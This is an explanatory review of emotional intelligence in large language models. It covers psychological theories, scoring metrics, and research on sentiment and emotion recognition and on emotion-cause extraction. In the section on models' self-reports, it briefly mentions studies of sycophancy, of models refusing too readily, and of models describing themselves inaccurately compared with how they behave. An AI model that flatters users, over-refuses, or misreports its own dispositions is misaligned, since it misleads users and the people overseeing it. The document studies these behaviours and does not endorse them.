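# Emotional intelligence in large language models: recognising sentiment, explaining emotions and replying with empathy

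## What is emotional intelligence, and what could it mean for a language model to have it?

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions, both one's own and other people's. Psychologists have studied it under that name since 1990, but they still disagree about whether it is a mental ability, like verbal or spatial ability, or a set of personality traits. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Few were first built with emotions in mind, but these models can label the emotion in a message, suggest what caused it and write a reply that readers find kind. Whether that counts as emotional intelligence depends partly on what psychologists mean by the term.

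### The ability view

In *Emotional intelligence*, Salovey and Mayer (1990) reviewed what psychologists knew about emotion and intelligence and proposed a framework for the skills that combine the two. Their definition covers keeping track of one's own and others' feelings, telling those feelings apart, and using that information to guide thought and action. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008) quote this definition in *Emotional Intelligence*.

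In 1997 Mayer and Salovey sorted these skills into four branches, running roughly from simple to complex. Mayer and colleagues illustrate them with a young man visiting a friend who lies unconscious in hospital after a car accident. He perceives emotions when he notices worry in the relatives' faces. He uses emotions to help his thinking when their anxiety draws his attention away from his own fears and the nervous energy of the moment moves him to talk to them. He understands emotions when he works out that such a sudden shock mixes surprise with sadness and will change with time. He manages his own emotions and theirs when he steadies himself, asks the parents how they are holding up and offers to help.

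On this view, emotional intelligence is an intelligence in the ordinary sense, so the way to measure it is to set problems and mark the answers. The best-known test, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), has eight tasks, two for each branch. One question asks which of four feelings (frustration, guilt, melancholy and fatigue) would most likely lead to anger if it grew stronger and was joined by a sense of injustice. The best answer is frustration. The marking key is based on the pooled answers of either 21 emotion researchers or a large sample of the general population.

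The model has since changed. In *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence*, Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016) define emotional intelligence as a capacity for valid reasoning about emotions and information related to them, which includes drawing on emotions to improve thought. They acknowledge that the four branches describe kinds of problem and may not match four separate mental abilities. Analyses of MSCEIT scores find between one and three underlying abilities, with no distinct one for using emotions. They also warn that people may not use the abilities they have, so someone who could work out what a friend feels may never do so.

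### The trait view

Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller *Emotional Intelligence* popularised the phrase and broadened it to include zeal, persistence and character. Other psychologists then built questionnaires around similarly broad lists of qualities. The most carefully argued version of this approach is not meant to measure an ability. Petrides and Mavroveli (2018), in *Theory and Applications of Trait Emotional Intelligence*, say that trait emotional intelligence concerns "people's beliefs about their emotions". The full version of their questionnaire, the TEIQue, has 153 items covering 15 facets, including empathy, assertiveness, impulse control and optimism. People rate how well each statement fits them, and there are no wrong answers.

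Petrides and Mavroveli argue that ability tests can't be marked the way a teacher marks arithmetic, because emotional experience is subjective. A scoring key based on consensus or expert opinion may reward a large vocabulary, conformity to social norms or textbook knowledge of emotions, and nobody can tell which. Mayer and colleagues reply that people judge their own emotional skills badly and that the questionnaires mostly measure personality. As evidence, they cite correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation between two measures. The overall score on the TEIQue, a questionnaire, correlates at −.70 with neuroticism and .65 with extraversion. For the MSCEIT, an ability test, the figures are −.08 and .11.

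Researchers have not settled which view is right for people. O'Connor, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*, separate the two views by method. Ability tests measure the best a person can do, while questionnaires measure what the person typically does and so often predict everyday behaviour better. O'Connor and colleagues note that people can fake a questionnaire, but still recommend one to non-specialists who have no particular reason to prefer an ability test. That advice does not carry over to language models, partly because of how developers make them.

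### Why a model's own account is a poor guide

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, largely by rewarding replies that people or other models prefer. In a zero-shot test, researchers give the finished model instructions for a task but no training examples. They can also fine-tune the model first, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task or style.

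*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers before and after post-training, and found that the post-trained models rated themselves more open, more agreeable, better at self-regulation and less neurotic. People answering such questions draw, however imperfectly, on their experience of getting angry and calming down. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) objects that many TEIQue items presuppose experience and a stable self, and that language models have neither.

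Researchers can test whether a model's self-ratings predict its behaviour without settling that philosophical point. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, did this for four traits from the trait model: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They reworded statements from published questionnaires to describe the advice a chatbot gives. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another's shoes became one about recommending that people do so. They then used these statements to write more than 2,000 realistic requests for advice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive course more than half the time. The comparison used only dilemmas that divided human annotators, so social convention did not dictate the models' answers.

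In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked whether the problem was the use of questionnaires borrowed from human psychology. He wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or padding answers, and put each to 25 models 30 times. The models' self-ratings were very consistent but had almost no relation to how people rated the same models' replies, with an average correlation of .09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but human raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness was the only trait with a moderate correlation (.40), and that estimate was uncertain.

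Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found a partial exception in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about one specific behaviour at a time, such as how carefully they intended to play a particular card game, and then had them do it in the same conversation. Across three tasks, stated intentions and behaviour correlated at .40, about what psychologists find in people. Broad personality questions did not predict behaviour. When the behaviour came in a fresh conversation, the correlation collapsed for most models, most sharply for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Much of the correlation therefore probably came from the model seeing its own earlier answer. Trait emotional intelligence questionnaires ask broad questions, so this exception is little evidence that they predict a model's behaviour.

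People do not easily meet the standard of empathy to which models might be held. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 968 participants rated their own empathy and then had conversations that language models scored for empathic communication. Self-rated empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in those scores.

That leaves performance, the only thing one can sensibly test in a model. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave models the same multiple-choice questions that psychologists give people. In one item, which they describe in *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels fear. The possible causes are that he has forgotten his office keys, heard laughter, seen a dog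 barking behind a fence, or heard footsteps in a dark alley. The footsteps are the right answer for a person or a model, and marking that answer correct requires no claim about an inner life. But Petrides and Mavroveli's complaint still applies. If a marking key rewards textbook knowledge of emotions, it will favour a system trained on textbooks, so even a high score needs interpreting.

### Three meanings of empathy

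Empathy overlaps with emotional intelligence, and the term causes at least as much confusion. Suppose a friend's dog has died. Cognitive empathy is working out that she is sad and why, affective empathy is feeling sad yourself, and empathic concern is wanting to help, for example by bringing her dinner. *The development of cognitive and affective empathy from ages 3 to 20* uses this three-way division, as do many other recent works in psychology.

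Not everyone uses "empathy" in all three senses. *Empathy at the Gates* observes that well-known critics of empathy often mean only the affective part. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* adopts a strict definition from de Vignemont and Singer, on which a person empathises only if another person's feeling causes a similar feeling in them and they know that it did. By that definition, a system that feels nothing cannot empathise, however good its replies, though it may empathise very well by a cognitive definition. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a chat transcript and still disagree over whether it shows empathy, because they define the word differently.

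Schlegel and colleagues note that researchers sometimes call the reasoning behind ability emotional intelligence cognitive empathy, and they think the models are capable of it. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* also expects AI to do well at recognising emotional states, but denies that current systems share people's feelings or care about them. That denial is a claim about the nature of these systems, which no test of their replies could confirm. Researchers can directly measure perceived empathy, which is how empathetic a reader or recipient judges a reply to be, whether a person or a model wrote it.

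### One message, four tasks

An invented message shows what researchers ask of the models:

> I got the job. I keep picking up the phone to tell Mum, and then I remember.

Sentiment classification means labelling a text as positive, negative or neutral. The only plainly emotional news in this message is good, and it contains no sad words, but most people would still call it negative, or mixed if the scheme allowed it. Any single label leaves out part of what the writer feels.

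Emotion recognition requires a more specific label. Grief is the obvious one, along with joy or pride, though the writer names none of them.

Finding the cause is harder. Researchers often frame this task as a search for emotion-cause pairs, in which one passage or utterance expresses an emotion and another states its cause. The joy has a stated cause, "I got the job", but the grief has none. A reader has to infer that Mum has died, and could be wrong, since she might have dementia or the two might no longer speak. Theories of emotion explain such cases through appraisal, a person's judgement of whether an event is wanted, expected or someone's fault. The writer wanted the job and did not want the loss, and reached for the phone because of the good news.

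The model also has to reply. "Congratulations! Your mum must be so proud" fits the first sentence of the message but would hurt the writer. A reply like "Congratulations. Of course she's the one you want to ring" responds to both halves of the message and leaves the writer room to say more. Researchers have to ask people which reply is best, because there is no answer key.

These tasks line up with three of the four branches. Assigning the two labels is perceiving emotions, giving the cause is understanding them, and replying is an attempt to manage someone else's. The fourth branch, using emotions, is the exception because it seems to need a mood to draw on. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* (Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues, 2024) tested that older model with the MSCEIT, leaving out the photographs, which it could not handle well, but keeping the questions on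 using emotions. Some of these ask which feelings would help with a particular activity. A model can answer them from what people have written about moods, so a correct answer shows that it knows how emotions help thinking, not that emotions help its own thinking.

### How to read the scores

For labelling tasks the usual measure is F1. Say that 10 messages in a large set express grief. A model marks 8 messages as grief, and 6 of those are right. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the true cases that it found, is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 combines the two:

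F1 = (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. If 10 of 500 messages expressed grief, a model that labelled every message as grief would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.02, and its F1 would be about 0.04. Some researchers multiply F1 by 100, so 0.67 becomes 67.

A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of individual scores). This lets readers compare studies that used different scales. The most common version is Cohen's d, where 0.50 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

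An Elo rating, which comes from chess, ranks models through head-to-head contests in which a judge picks the better of two replies. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of their contests.

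## How well do language models recognise sentiment and emotion in text?

Sentiment classification is the oldest and simplest of the four tasks, and researchers have long studied it using reviews. One standard English test, SST-2, uses sentences from film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. For several years the usual way to do well on it was to fine-tune a small pretrained model, such as Google's BERT, on thousands of labelled sentences. With ChatGPT, anyone could paste in a sentence and ask for its sentiment without fine-tuning a model.

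In *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT, with no task training, labelled 93.1% of 872 SST-2 sentences correctly. A fine-tuned BERT scored 95.5%, and the best specialised system, a far larger fine-tuned model, scored 97.5%.

A phone review might praise the camera and complain about the battery, so in aspect-based sentiment analysis a model labels the feeling towards one feature at a time. Here too ChatGPT roughly matched BERT. Both scored 84% on restaurant reviews, and on laptop reviews ChatGPT scored 76% and BERT 78%. The best specialised systems scored 90% on restaurant reviews and 84% on laptop reviews.

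ChatGPT beat BERT at labelling sentiment in restaurant reviews that contained negation ("never") or speculation ("might have been better"). It labelled 80% of aspects correctly in reviews with negation, against BERT's 71%, and 77% against 64% in those with speculation. The two tied exactly at labelling whole sentences from film reviews. BERT had trained on ordinary reviews, so the gap partly reflects how badly that training carried over to harder ones.

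ChatGPT did much worse when it had to pick out the aspects as well as label them. On laptop reviews its F1 was 49, against 66 for BERT, but much of that gap came from the marking. For the sentence "Runs real quick", the dataset marks "Runs" as positive, while ChatGPT answered "Speed". When Wang and colleagues accepted sensible answers like this, ChatGPT's F1 rose to 73. They concede that this was lenient and perhaps unfair to BERT, whose answers they did not re-mark. The example still matters for almost every result below, because fine-tuning teaches a model a dataset's conventions along with the task, while a model working from instructions has to infer them.

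Language models can struggle to recognise neutral text. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model given only instructions reached an F1 of 0.91 on SST-2, which has only positive and negative labels, but 0.61 on SB10k, which also has a neutral label. A Gemini model fell from 0.85 to 0.53. The datasets differ in other ways, but many of the errors involved neutral text. The GPT model found only 52% of the neutral texts and the Gemini model 37%, and fewer than half the texts each model called negative had that label in the dataset. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting) raised the GPT model's F1 on SB10k to 0.69.

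Aspect-based results from the past two years depend on how much the model has to produce. In *A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Şilcenco, Machado and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and Llama 3 both scored over 85% accuracy on 10,814 reviews of physical shops in several languages. Compound tasks, in which a model must extract several linked elements of an opinion, are harder. In *LLaMA-Based Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Šmíd, Přibáň and Král, 2025), every open model tested struggled with them when given only instructions or a few examples, but one of those models, once fine-tuned, beat the previous best systems on all four tasks. *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource* (2026) compares these approaches in seven European languages. Fine-tuned large models did best, especially on the complex tasks, and few-shot prompting came close on the simpler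 ones.

### Languages other than English

Outside English, whether fine-tuning or prompting works better seems to depend on how much labelled text a language has. Turkish has a good deal, as well as its own BERT model. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), fine-tuned versions of that model beat prompted large language models at classifying texts as positive, negative or neutral. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports the opposite result for a language with few such resources. GPT-5 with a few examples reached an F1 of 62, which is still poor for a three-way choice, while the best fine-tuned model, one pretrained on African languages, reached 54. Gemini 3 scored 57 with or without the examples.

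The widest comparison of emotion recognition across languages is *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), which collects nearly 100,000 short texts in 28 languages. Fluent speakers marked each text with any of six emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) or none. The researchers tested five open models, giving each eight worked examples. The highest F1 score from any model, out of 100, was 80 for Hindi, 66 for English, 27 for Yoruba and 20 for Emakhuwa, a language spoken mainly in Mozambique.

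Those figures do not rank languages fairly, because the texts differ. Annotators wrote the Hindi sentences on set topics, and about 80% of the test sentences carry a single label. The Yoruba texts come from the news. Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa can be compared directly, because the Emakhuwa sentences are translations of the Portuguese ones. The model with the best average, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 40 on the Portuguese and 20 on the Emakhuwa, so changing only the language halved its score. The models also tended to do better with English instructions, even when the text was in another language. All five models are now old, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap, though the GPT-5 result suggests they have not closed it.

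A shortage of text can't fully explain why models do worse in some languages. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tests models on situations that provoke different feelings in different cultures. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.76 in English but 0.58 in Chinese and 0.59 in Japanese, which both have plenty of text. Those scores are about the same as its score in Swahili (0.61), even though either of the two most common human answers counted as correct. The paper's explanation is that the models have absorbed Western norms about what people feel and when.

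### Twenty-eight labels instead of two

The standard English test of fine-grained emotion is GoEmotions, a set of 58,011 Reddit comments. Three to five people labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or as neutral, and the dataset keeps every vote. All the annotators chose the same emotion for only 14% of comments, and for 6% no two of them shared a label.

Most researchers reduce the annotators' votes to one answer and count how often a model gives it. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the votes and tested whether models spread their answers the way people do. They chose 2,000 comments: 500 with full agreement, 1,000 with partial agreement and 500 with none. They gave each comment to four models 40 times, across four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. An equal number of questions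 on a second dataset brought the total to 640,000 responses. They then compared the share of a model's responses that named each emotion with the share of annotators' votes for it.

Their measure of the distance between the two is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Call the human distribution p and the model's q, and let m be the average of the two. Then:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ)

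KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly m approximates p (or q), and the sum runs over all labels k. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common.

If three of five annotators read a sarcastic comment as amusement and two as annoyance, and the model always answers annoyance, then the annotators' distribution p is (0.6, 0.4), the model's distribution q is (0, 1) and their average m is (0.3, 0.7), with amusement listed first.

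KL(p‖m) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.7) = 0.600 − 0.323 = 0.277

KL(q‖m) = 1 × log₂(1/0.7) = 0.515

JSD = (0.277 + 0.515) / 2 ≈ 0.40

If the model had always chosen amusement, as the majority did, the JSD would have been 0.24. A majority-vote test would give that model full marks, but the JSD penalises it for never choosing another emotion.

Inoshita and colleagues compared the four zero-shot models with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that had already been fine-tuned on GoEmotions. The table gives each model's average divergence, the correlation between its uncertainty and the annotators', and how much more or less weight it gave to two of the labels than the annotators did.

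| Model | Divergence from annotators | Correlation of uncertainty | Disapproval | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 0.30 | 0.47 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 | +0.27 | −0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 | +0.16 | −0.04 |

On average, all four zero-shot models' answers were further from the annotators' than those of the model in the worked example. Three of them found far too much disapproval and too little neutral text. Qwen3-8B instead leaned towards neutral, and Inoshita and colleagues think it scored best because cautious answers are seldom very wrong.

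The same thing happened on EmoBank, a set of about 10,000 English sentences that people rated from 1 to 5 for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how in control). Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error because it kept its ratings near the middle of the scale. GPT-5.4-mini made larger errors but was better at telling pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones. Its valence ratings had a correlation of .67 with the human ratings, compared with .49 for Qwen3-8B. No model had a correlation above .34 for arousal or dominance.

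RoBERTa had an advantage because it was trained on this corpus. It may even have trained on some of the test comments, since Inoshita and colleagues describe sampling from the whole corpus. Zero divergence is also an unrealistic target, because a second panel of five people would not reproduce the first panel's votes. But neither point explains the results on comments where every annotator agreed. On those, RoBERTa's divergence was 0.10, while the zero-shot models' ranged from 0.31 to 0.56. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, because these comments had no uncertainty to capture and the models still often gave a different label. Correcting the models' answers afterwards for their habitual biases cut the divergence of three of them by 12% to 14%, but it remained much higher than RoBERTa's.

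### Why gratitude is easy and realization hard

The four models recognised some emotions far better than others. Their answers correlated with the annotators' at .63 to .76 for gratitude, but at only .06 to .18 for realization, GoEmotions' label for the moment when a person becomes aware of something.

Grateful people tend to write "thank you", but people who have just realised something write things like "Wait, so that's why he never called back", where no single word reveals the emotion and the reader has to work out what the writer knew a minute earlier. Inoshita and colleagues measured this difference with a score for each emotion, which combined how close the emotion's name is in meaning to the comments that carry it with how many of those comments contain a word from a published list for that emotion. The score correlated at .51 with how well the models matched people, which leaves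 most of the variation unexplained, and the word list alone did not predict the results reliably. Annotators may also agree less about realization, which would lower any model's score.

In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) studied seven small open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). When they asked the smallest for the emotion in "Btw–I love your flair!", which GoEmotions labels as love, it replied "Positive Emotional State". Even when given the full list of labels, none of the seven got an F1 above 0.29.

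Iyer and colleagues then recorded each model's internal activity as it read 36,308 comments, and a program grouped the comments by similarity, without labels. In all seven models, the comments divided most cleanly into two groups, roughly positive and negative. Fear and nervousness nearly always fell close together, as did embarrassment and remorse. A simple classifier trained on the same internal activity could still recover many of these finer distinctions. A small model's internal activity may therefore represent an emotion such as nervousness more accurately than its answer does, and part of its low score comes from failing to turn that activity into the right word. These results also help to explain why models recognise sentiment so much better than emotion.

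### Do larger models do better?

The models in both of those studies were small or mid-sized, and results on larger ones are mixed. *EmoS* (2026) includes a test on 800 GoEmotions comments with high-confidence labels. Gemini 3, one of the strongest models of its time, got 61% of them right, compared with 58% for a Qwen-3 model. Fine-tuning raised the Qwen-3 model's score to 70%. Gemini 3 produced fewer false positives than the Qwen-3 model but missed many of the rarer emotions.

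In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026) found that large language models outperformed small fine-tuned models on 938 sentences from app reviews, which annotators had labelled with eight emotions or as neutral. With example sentences in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.64, GPT-5.2 reached 0.58 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.54. The best small fine-tuned models reached 0.39 and 0.45, depending on the set-up, and one of them never predicted fear, anger or surprise.

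The most likely reason for the difference is the number of training examples. GoEmotions has more than 40,000 comments to train on, while the app reviews had only 24 sentences expressing fear and 27 expressing anger, which is too few to learn from. Motger and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write extra reviews for the rare emotions. Adding 100 per emotion to the training data raised one fine-tuned model's F1 from 0.39 to 0.56, and also penalising the model more heavily for missing rare emotions raised it to 0.59. The model was then nearly as good as the best large model and ran up to a thousand times faster.

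Larger models also struggled with the hard categories. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.83 on both joy and sadness but 0.42 on fear and 0.30 on surprise, though the last two scores are uncertain because they are based on so few sentences. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026), which tested how well models judge the intensity of an emotion, also found that fine-tuning helped most on fear and surprise. Fine-tuning raised Mistral models' scores from 58% to 81% on fear and from 42% to 62% on surprise. All the large models in these tests now have successors, which may well do better.

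### Whose answer counts as correct?

Each of these scores depends on someone's judgement of what a text expresses. For BRIGHTER, Muhammad and colleagues aim to label the emotion most people would think the writer felt, and they do not claim to know what the writer actually felt. GoEmotions takes the same approach. Scores on both therefore measure agreement with readers, who can be wrong about the writer's feelings.

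In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts with pictures from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland, who had written them after emotional events. The writers described the event and labelled the emotion they had put into each post. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers per post then tried to work out the writer's answers.

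Individual readers scored an F1 of 0.47 against the authors' labels, and a majority vote of the three scored barely higher (0.48). The readers agreed with one another more than with the authors (0.57), often sharing a reading that the author had not intended.

CLIP, a small model that handles text and images, did slightly better than the readers, scoring 0.51 after Bagdon and colleagues fine-tuned it on the remaining posts. Its overall lead over individual readers was statistically significant, but its lead over the majority vote was not. It beat the majority vote on fear (0.56 against 0.45) and surprise (0.50 against 0.34) and lost to it on sadness and disgust. Unlike the readers, CLIP had been trained on thousands of authors' own labels. Qwen3-VL-8B, a chat model without that training, scored 0.49, about level with the readers.

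Both people and models struggled mainly because the posts leave out information. When Bagdon and colleagues sorted the posts by how closely readers' descriptions of the event matched the author's, readers' F1 was 0.61 in the quarter with the closest matches and 0.34 in the quarter with the weakest. CLIP improved from 0.51 to 0.60 when trained on the author's description of the event instead of the post. About one post in ten expressed a different main emotion from the one the author had felt. Similarly, a reader of the message about the new job and Mum who doesn't know what happened to Mum can't work it out through emotional skill.

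Writers' own labels can also expose a bias that readers' labels hide. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. In 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and emotion, classifiers mistook negative posts for positive ones, or the reverse, more often when men wrote them. They never did significantly worse on women's posts. The nine open language models tested showed the same pattern, but Smirnov and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because it was not in their preregistered plan. For privacy reasons, they did not send the posts to large commercial models.

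The effect is big enough to mislead researchers. Suppose that 10% of men's posts and 10% of women's posts express loneliness, and that a classifier misses 30% of the men's and 20% of the women's. A researcher would find loneliness in 7% of men's posts and 8% of women's, and report that women express it 14% more often. In nearly half the combinations of classifier and mood that Smirnov and colleagues checked, the false difference would have exceeded 10%. The average difference was largest for excitement and smallest for annoyance.

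The cause is still unclear. Men may put less of what they feel into words, so that the text lacks the information, as many of Bagdon and colleagues' posts did. In a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, human annotators also did worse for men, picking the wrong emotion 28% of the time, compared with 24% for women. If annotators make the same mistakes when labelling both the training and test data, a model that repeats those mistakes will look accurate.

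Most datasets use some form of majority vote to choose labels, but even similar annotators can disagree. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) reports on three research assistants who labelled the emotions in each sentence of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. All three were women in their mid-twenties and native English speakers. The two who labelled most of the book chose the same first emotion for 42% of sentences and shared at least one emotion on 62%. Neither set of labels is clearly wrong for "Chew it well, he thought, and get all the juices", where the old man eats raw fish to keep up his strength. One annotator chose disgust, anger and anticipation, while another chose anger and anticipation and added a word of her own, determination.

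Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, looked for patterns in how annotators disagree and checked them against the individual votes in GoEmotions and BRIGHTER. Annotators regularly substitute certain emotions for each other. When one Hemingway annotator chose anger, another chose disgust 2.4 times as often as she usually did. Some annotators choose more labels than others, and some merge similar emotions, such as sadness and grief, that others keep separate. The third assistant labelled only 184 of the 1,677 sentences, so most of her apparent disagreement came from sentences she left unlabelled. In BRIGHTER, people disagreed much more about whether fear was present than about whether anger was, but once they agreed that an emotion was present, they differed by similar amounts on how strong it was.

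A majority vote discards all of this, and even the vote shares that Inoshita and colleagues used lose some of it. Suppose two annotators choose fear. If the third chooses both fear and anticipation, she sees a blend, but if she chooses only anticipation, she disagrees with the other two. A majority vote returns fear in both cases.

How researchers treat these votes also affects which model looks best. When Ohman and Koufakou trained classifiers on the Hemingway labels, those that learned from a single fixed set of labels tended to get higher F1, while those that learned from vote shares gave probabilities closer to the actual spread of opinion.

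## Can they work out what caused an emotion?

An emotion label doesn't explain why the person feels that way, even if every annotator agrees on it. Some researchers test whether a model can identify the cause by asking it to find the passage that states it. Others describe a situation and ask what the person in it would feel, or name the feeling and ask what must have happened. A few questions in the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, a multiple-choice test written for people, are of the latter kind.

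### Finding the cause in a text

The easiest task gives the model the emotion and asks only for its cause. The example in *Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction* (Xia and Ding, 2019) is a short news item in which a policeman brings an old man his lost money and tells him that the thief has been caught, and the old man is very happy. Given the text and the word "happy", the model should return two clauses, one about the visit and one about the thief.

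Xia and Ding objected that someone has to mark the emotions beforehand, which nobody does for ordinary messages. They proposed a harder task in which a system receives only the text and has to find every emotion-cause pair. Their own system, a small neural network that predates today's chatbots, reached an F1 of 61 on 1,945 Chinese news items. Giving it the correct emotions raised its F1 for finding causes from 65 to 75, and giving it the correct causes raised its F1 for finding emotions from 83 to 90. A system that misses one half of a pair is therefore more likely to miss the other. About 90% of the items contained only one pair, which makes them simpler than most conversations.

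In 2023 Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 documents from this corpus. It did well when given the emotion and asked for its cause, with an F1 of 74 against 69 for a specialised system. It did poorly when it had to find the emotion-cause pairs itself, scoring 52 against 65 for a specialised system. With so few documents, the five-point lead could be luck, but the 13-point deficit is less likely to be. As in their tests on reviews, some of the deficit may come from the dataset's conventions, since ChatGPT sometimes gave sensible answers that the annotators had not listed.

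### Causes in conversation

In a conversation, the cause of one person's emotion is often something that someone else said. For a conversation made up of utterances u₁, u₂ and so on, the correct answer is a set of pairs:

P = {(uₑ, u_c) : u_c causes the emotion expressed in uₑ}

An utterance can have several causes and can be its own cause, as in "I've lost my passport and I'm terrified".

Suppose that Ben and Ana are waiting for news of their dog. Ben says, "The vet rang, and the lump is benign" (u₁), and Ana answers, "Oh, thank God" (u₂). Ben adds, "And she's only charging us for one visit" (u₃). "That's the best news I've had all month," says Ana (u₄). Her relief in u₂ comes from u₁, while her joy in u₄ has two causes, u₁ and u₃. If Ben's remarks count as neutral, the answer is:

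P = {(u₂, u₁), (u₄, u₁), (u₄, u₃)}

A model that returns only (u₂, u₁) and (u₄, u₃) has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and a respectable F1 of 0.80. It finds a cause for each emotion but misses one of the three correct pairs, so it gives a smaller vet's bill as the only thing that made Ana's month.

Researchers mostly use three English datasets for this task. *Recognizing Emotion Cause in Conversations* (2020) introduced RECCON, which consists mainly of short everyday dialogues. *Multimodal Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction in Conversations* (2021) introduced ECF (Emotion-Cause-in-Friends), which has 1,374 conversations from the sitcom *Friends*, with audio and video. ConvECPE has only 151 conversations, but they are far longer, with about 63 emotion-cause pairs each, compared with about 7 in ECF.

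In 2024, ECF became the basis of Task 3 at SemEval, a recurring competition in language processing. In the text-only part, teams had to find each emotion-cause pair, name the emotion and mark the exact words that stated the cause. *PetKaz at SemEval-2024 Task 3* (Kazakov, Petukhova and Kochmar, 2024) describes the system that came second of 15, with an F1 of only 0.264 even with partial credit for overlapping words. The system used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to label the emotions and a small neural network to find the causes.

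The score is low partly because Kazakov and colleagues submitted whole utterances instead of looking for the exact words. They did this because they couldn't see why the annotators had chosen some of those words. GPT-3.5 also often labelled greetings and thanks as joy, while the dataset treats them as neutral. Fine-tuning raised its F1 on emotions from 0.54 to 0.64. It did worse when its prompt included an example of each emotion than when it had instructions alone.

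Kazakov and colleagues also noticed that some pairs in the data have the cause after the emotion. A later remark can explain an earlier feeling but can't have triggered it, so the annotators seem to have used one label for two different relations.

### Asking about one pair at a time

A model might miss a pair because it doesn't recognise the cause, or because it has to find and list too many things at once. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Generation or Judgement?* They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked them three kinds of question. A whole-conversation question asks for every emotion and its causes in one answer. A single-utterance question asks what emotion one utterance expresses and which utterances caused it. A pair question is a yes-or-no question about whether one given utterance caused the emotion in another.

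Ana and Ben's conversation would take one whole-conversation question, four single-utterance questions or 16 pair questions. The number of pair questions grows quickly with length, so Feng and colleagues also tried asking only about the emotional utterance itself and the four before it as possible causes. Between 87% and 94% of causes in the three datasets are among these utterances. The restriction cuts the 16 questions to 10, and it saves far more in a long conversation.

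The table gives the F1 scores, out of 100, for Llama 3.1 8B, the model they used most.

| Type of question | Possible causes | ECF | ConvECPE | RECCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Nearby utterances | 57.3 | 39.0 | 56.5 |
| Single utterance | Nearby utterances | 60.3 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Pair | Nearby utterances | 62.1 | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| Pair | Any utterance | 60.8 | 46.9 | 58.2 |

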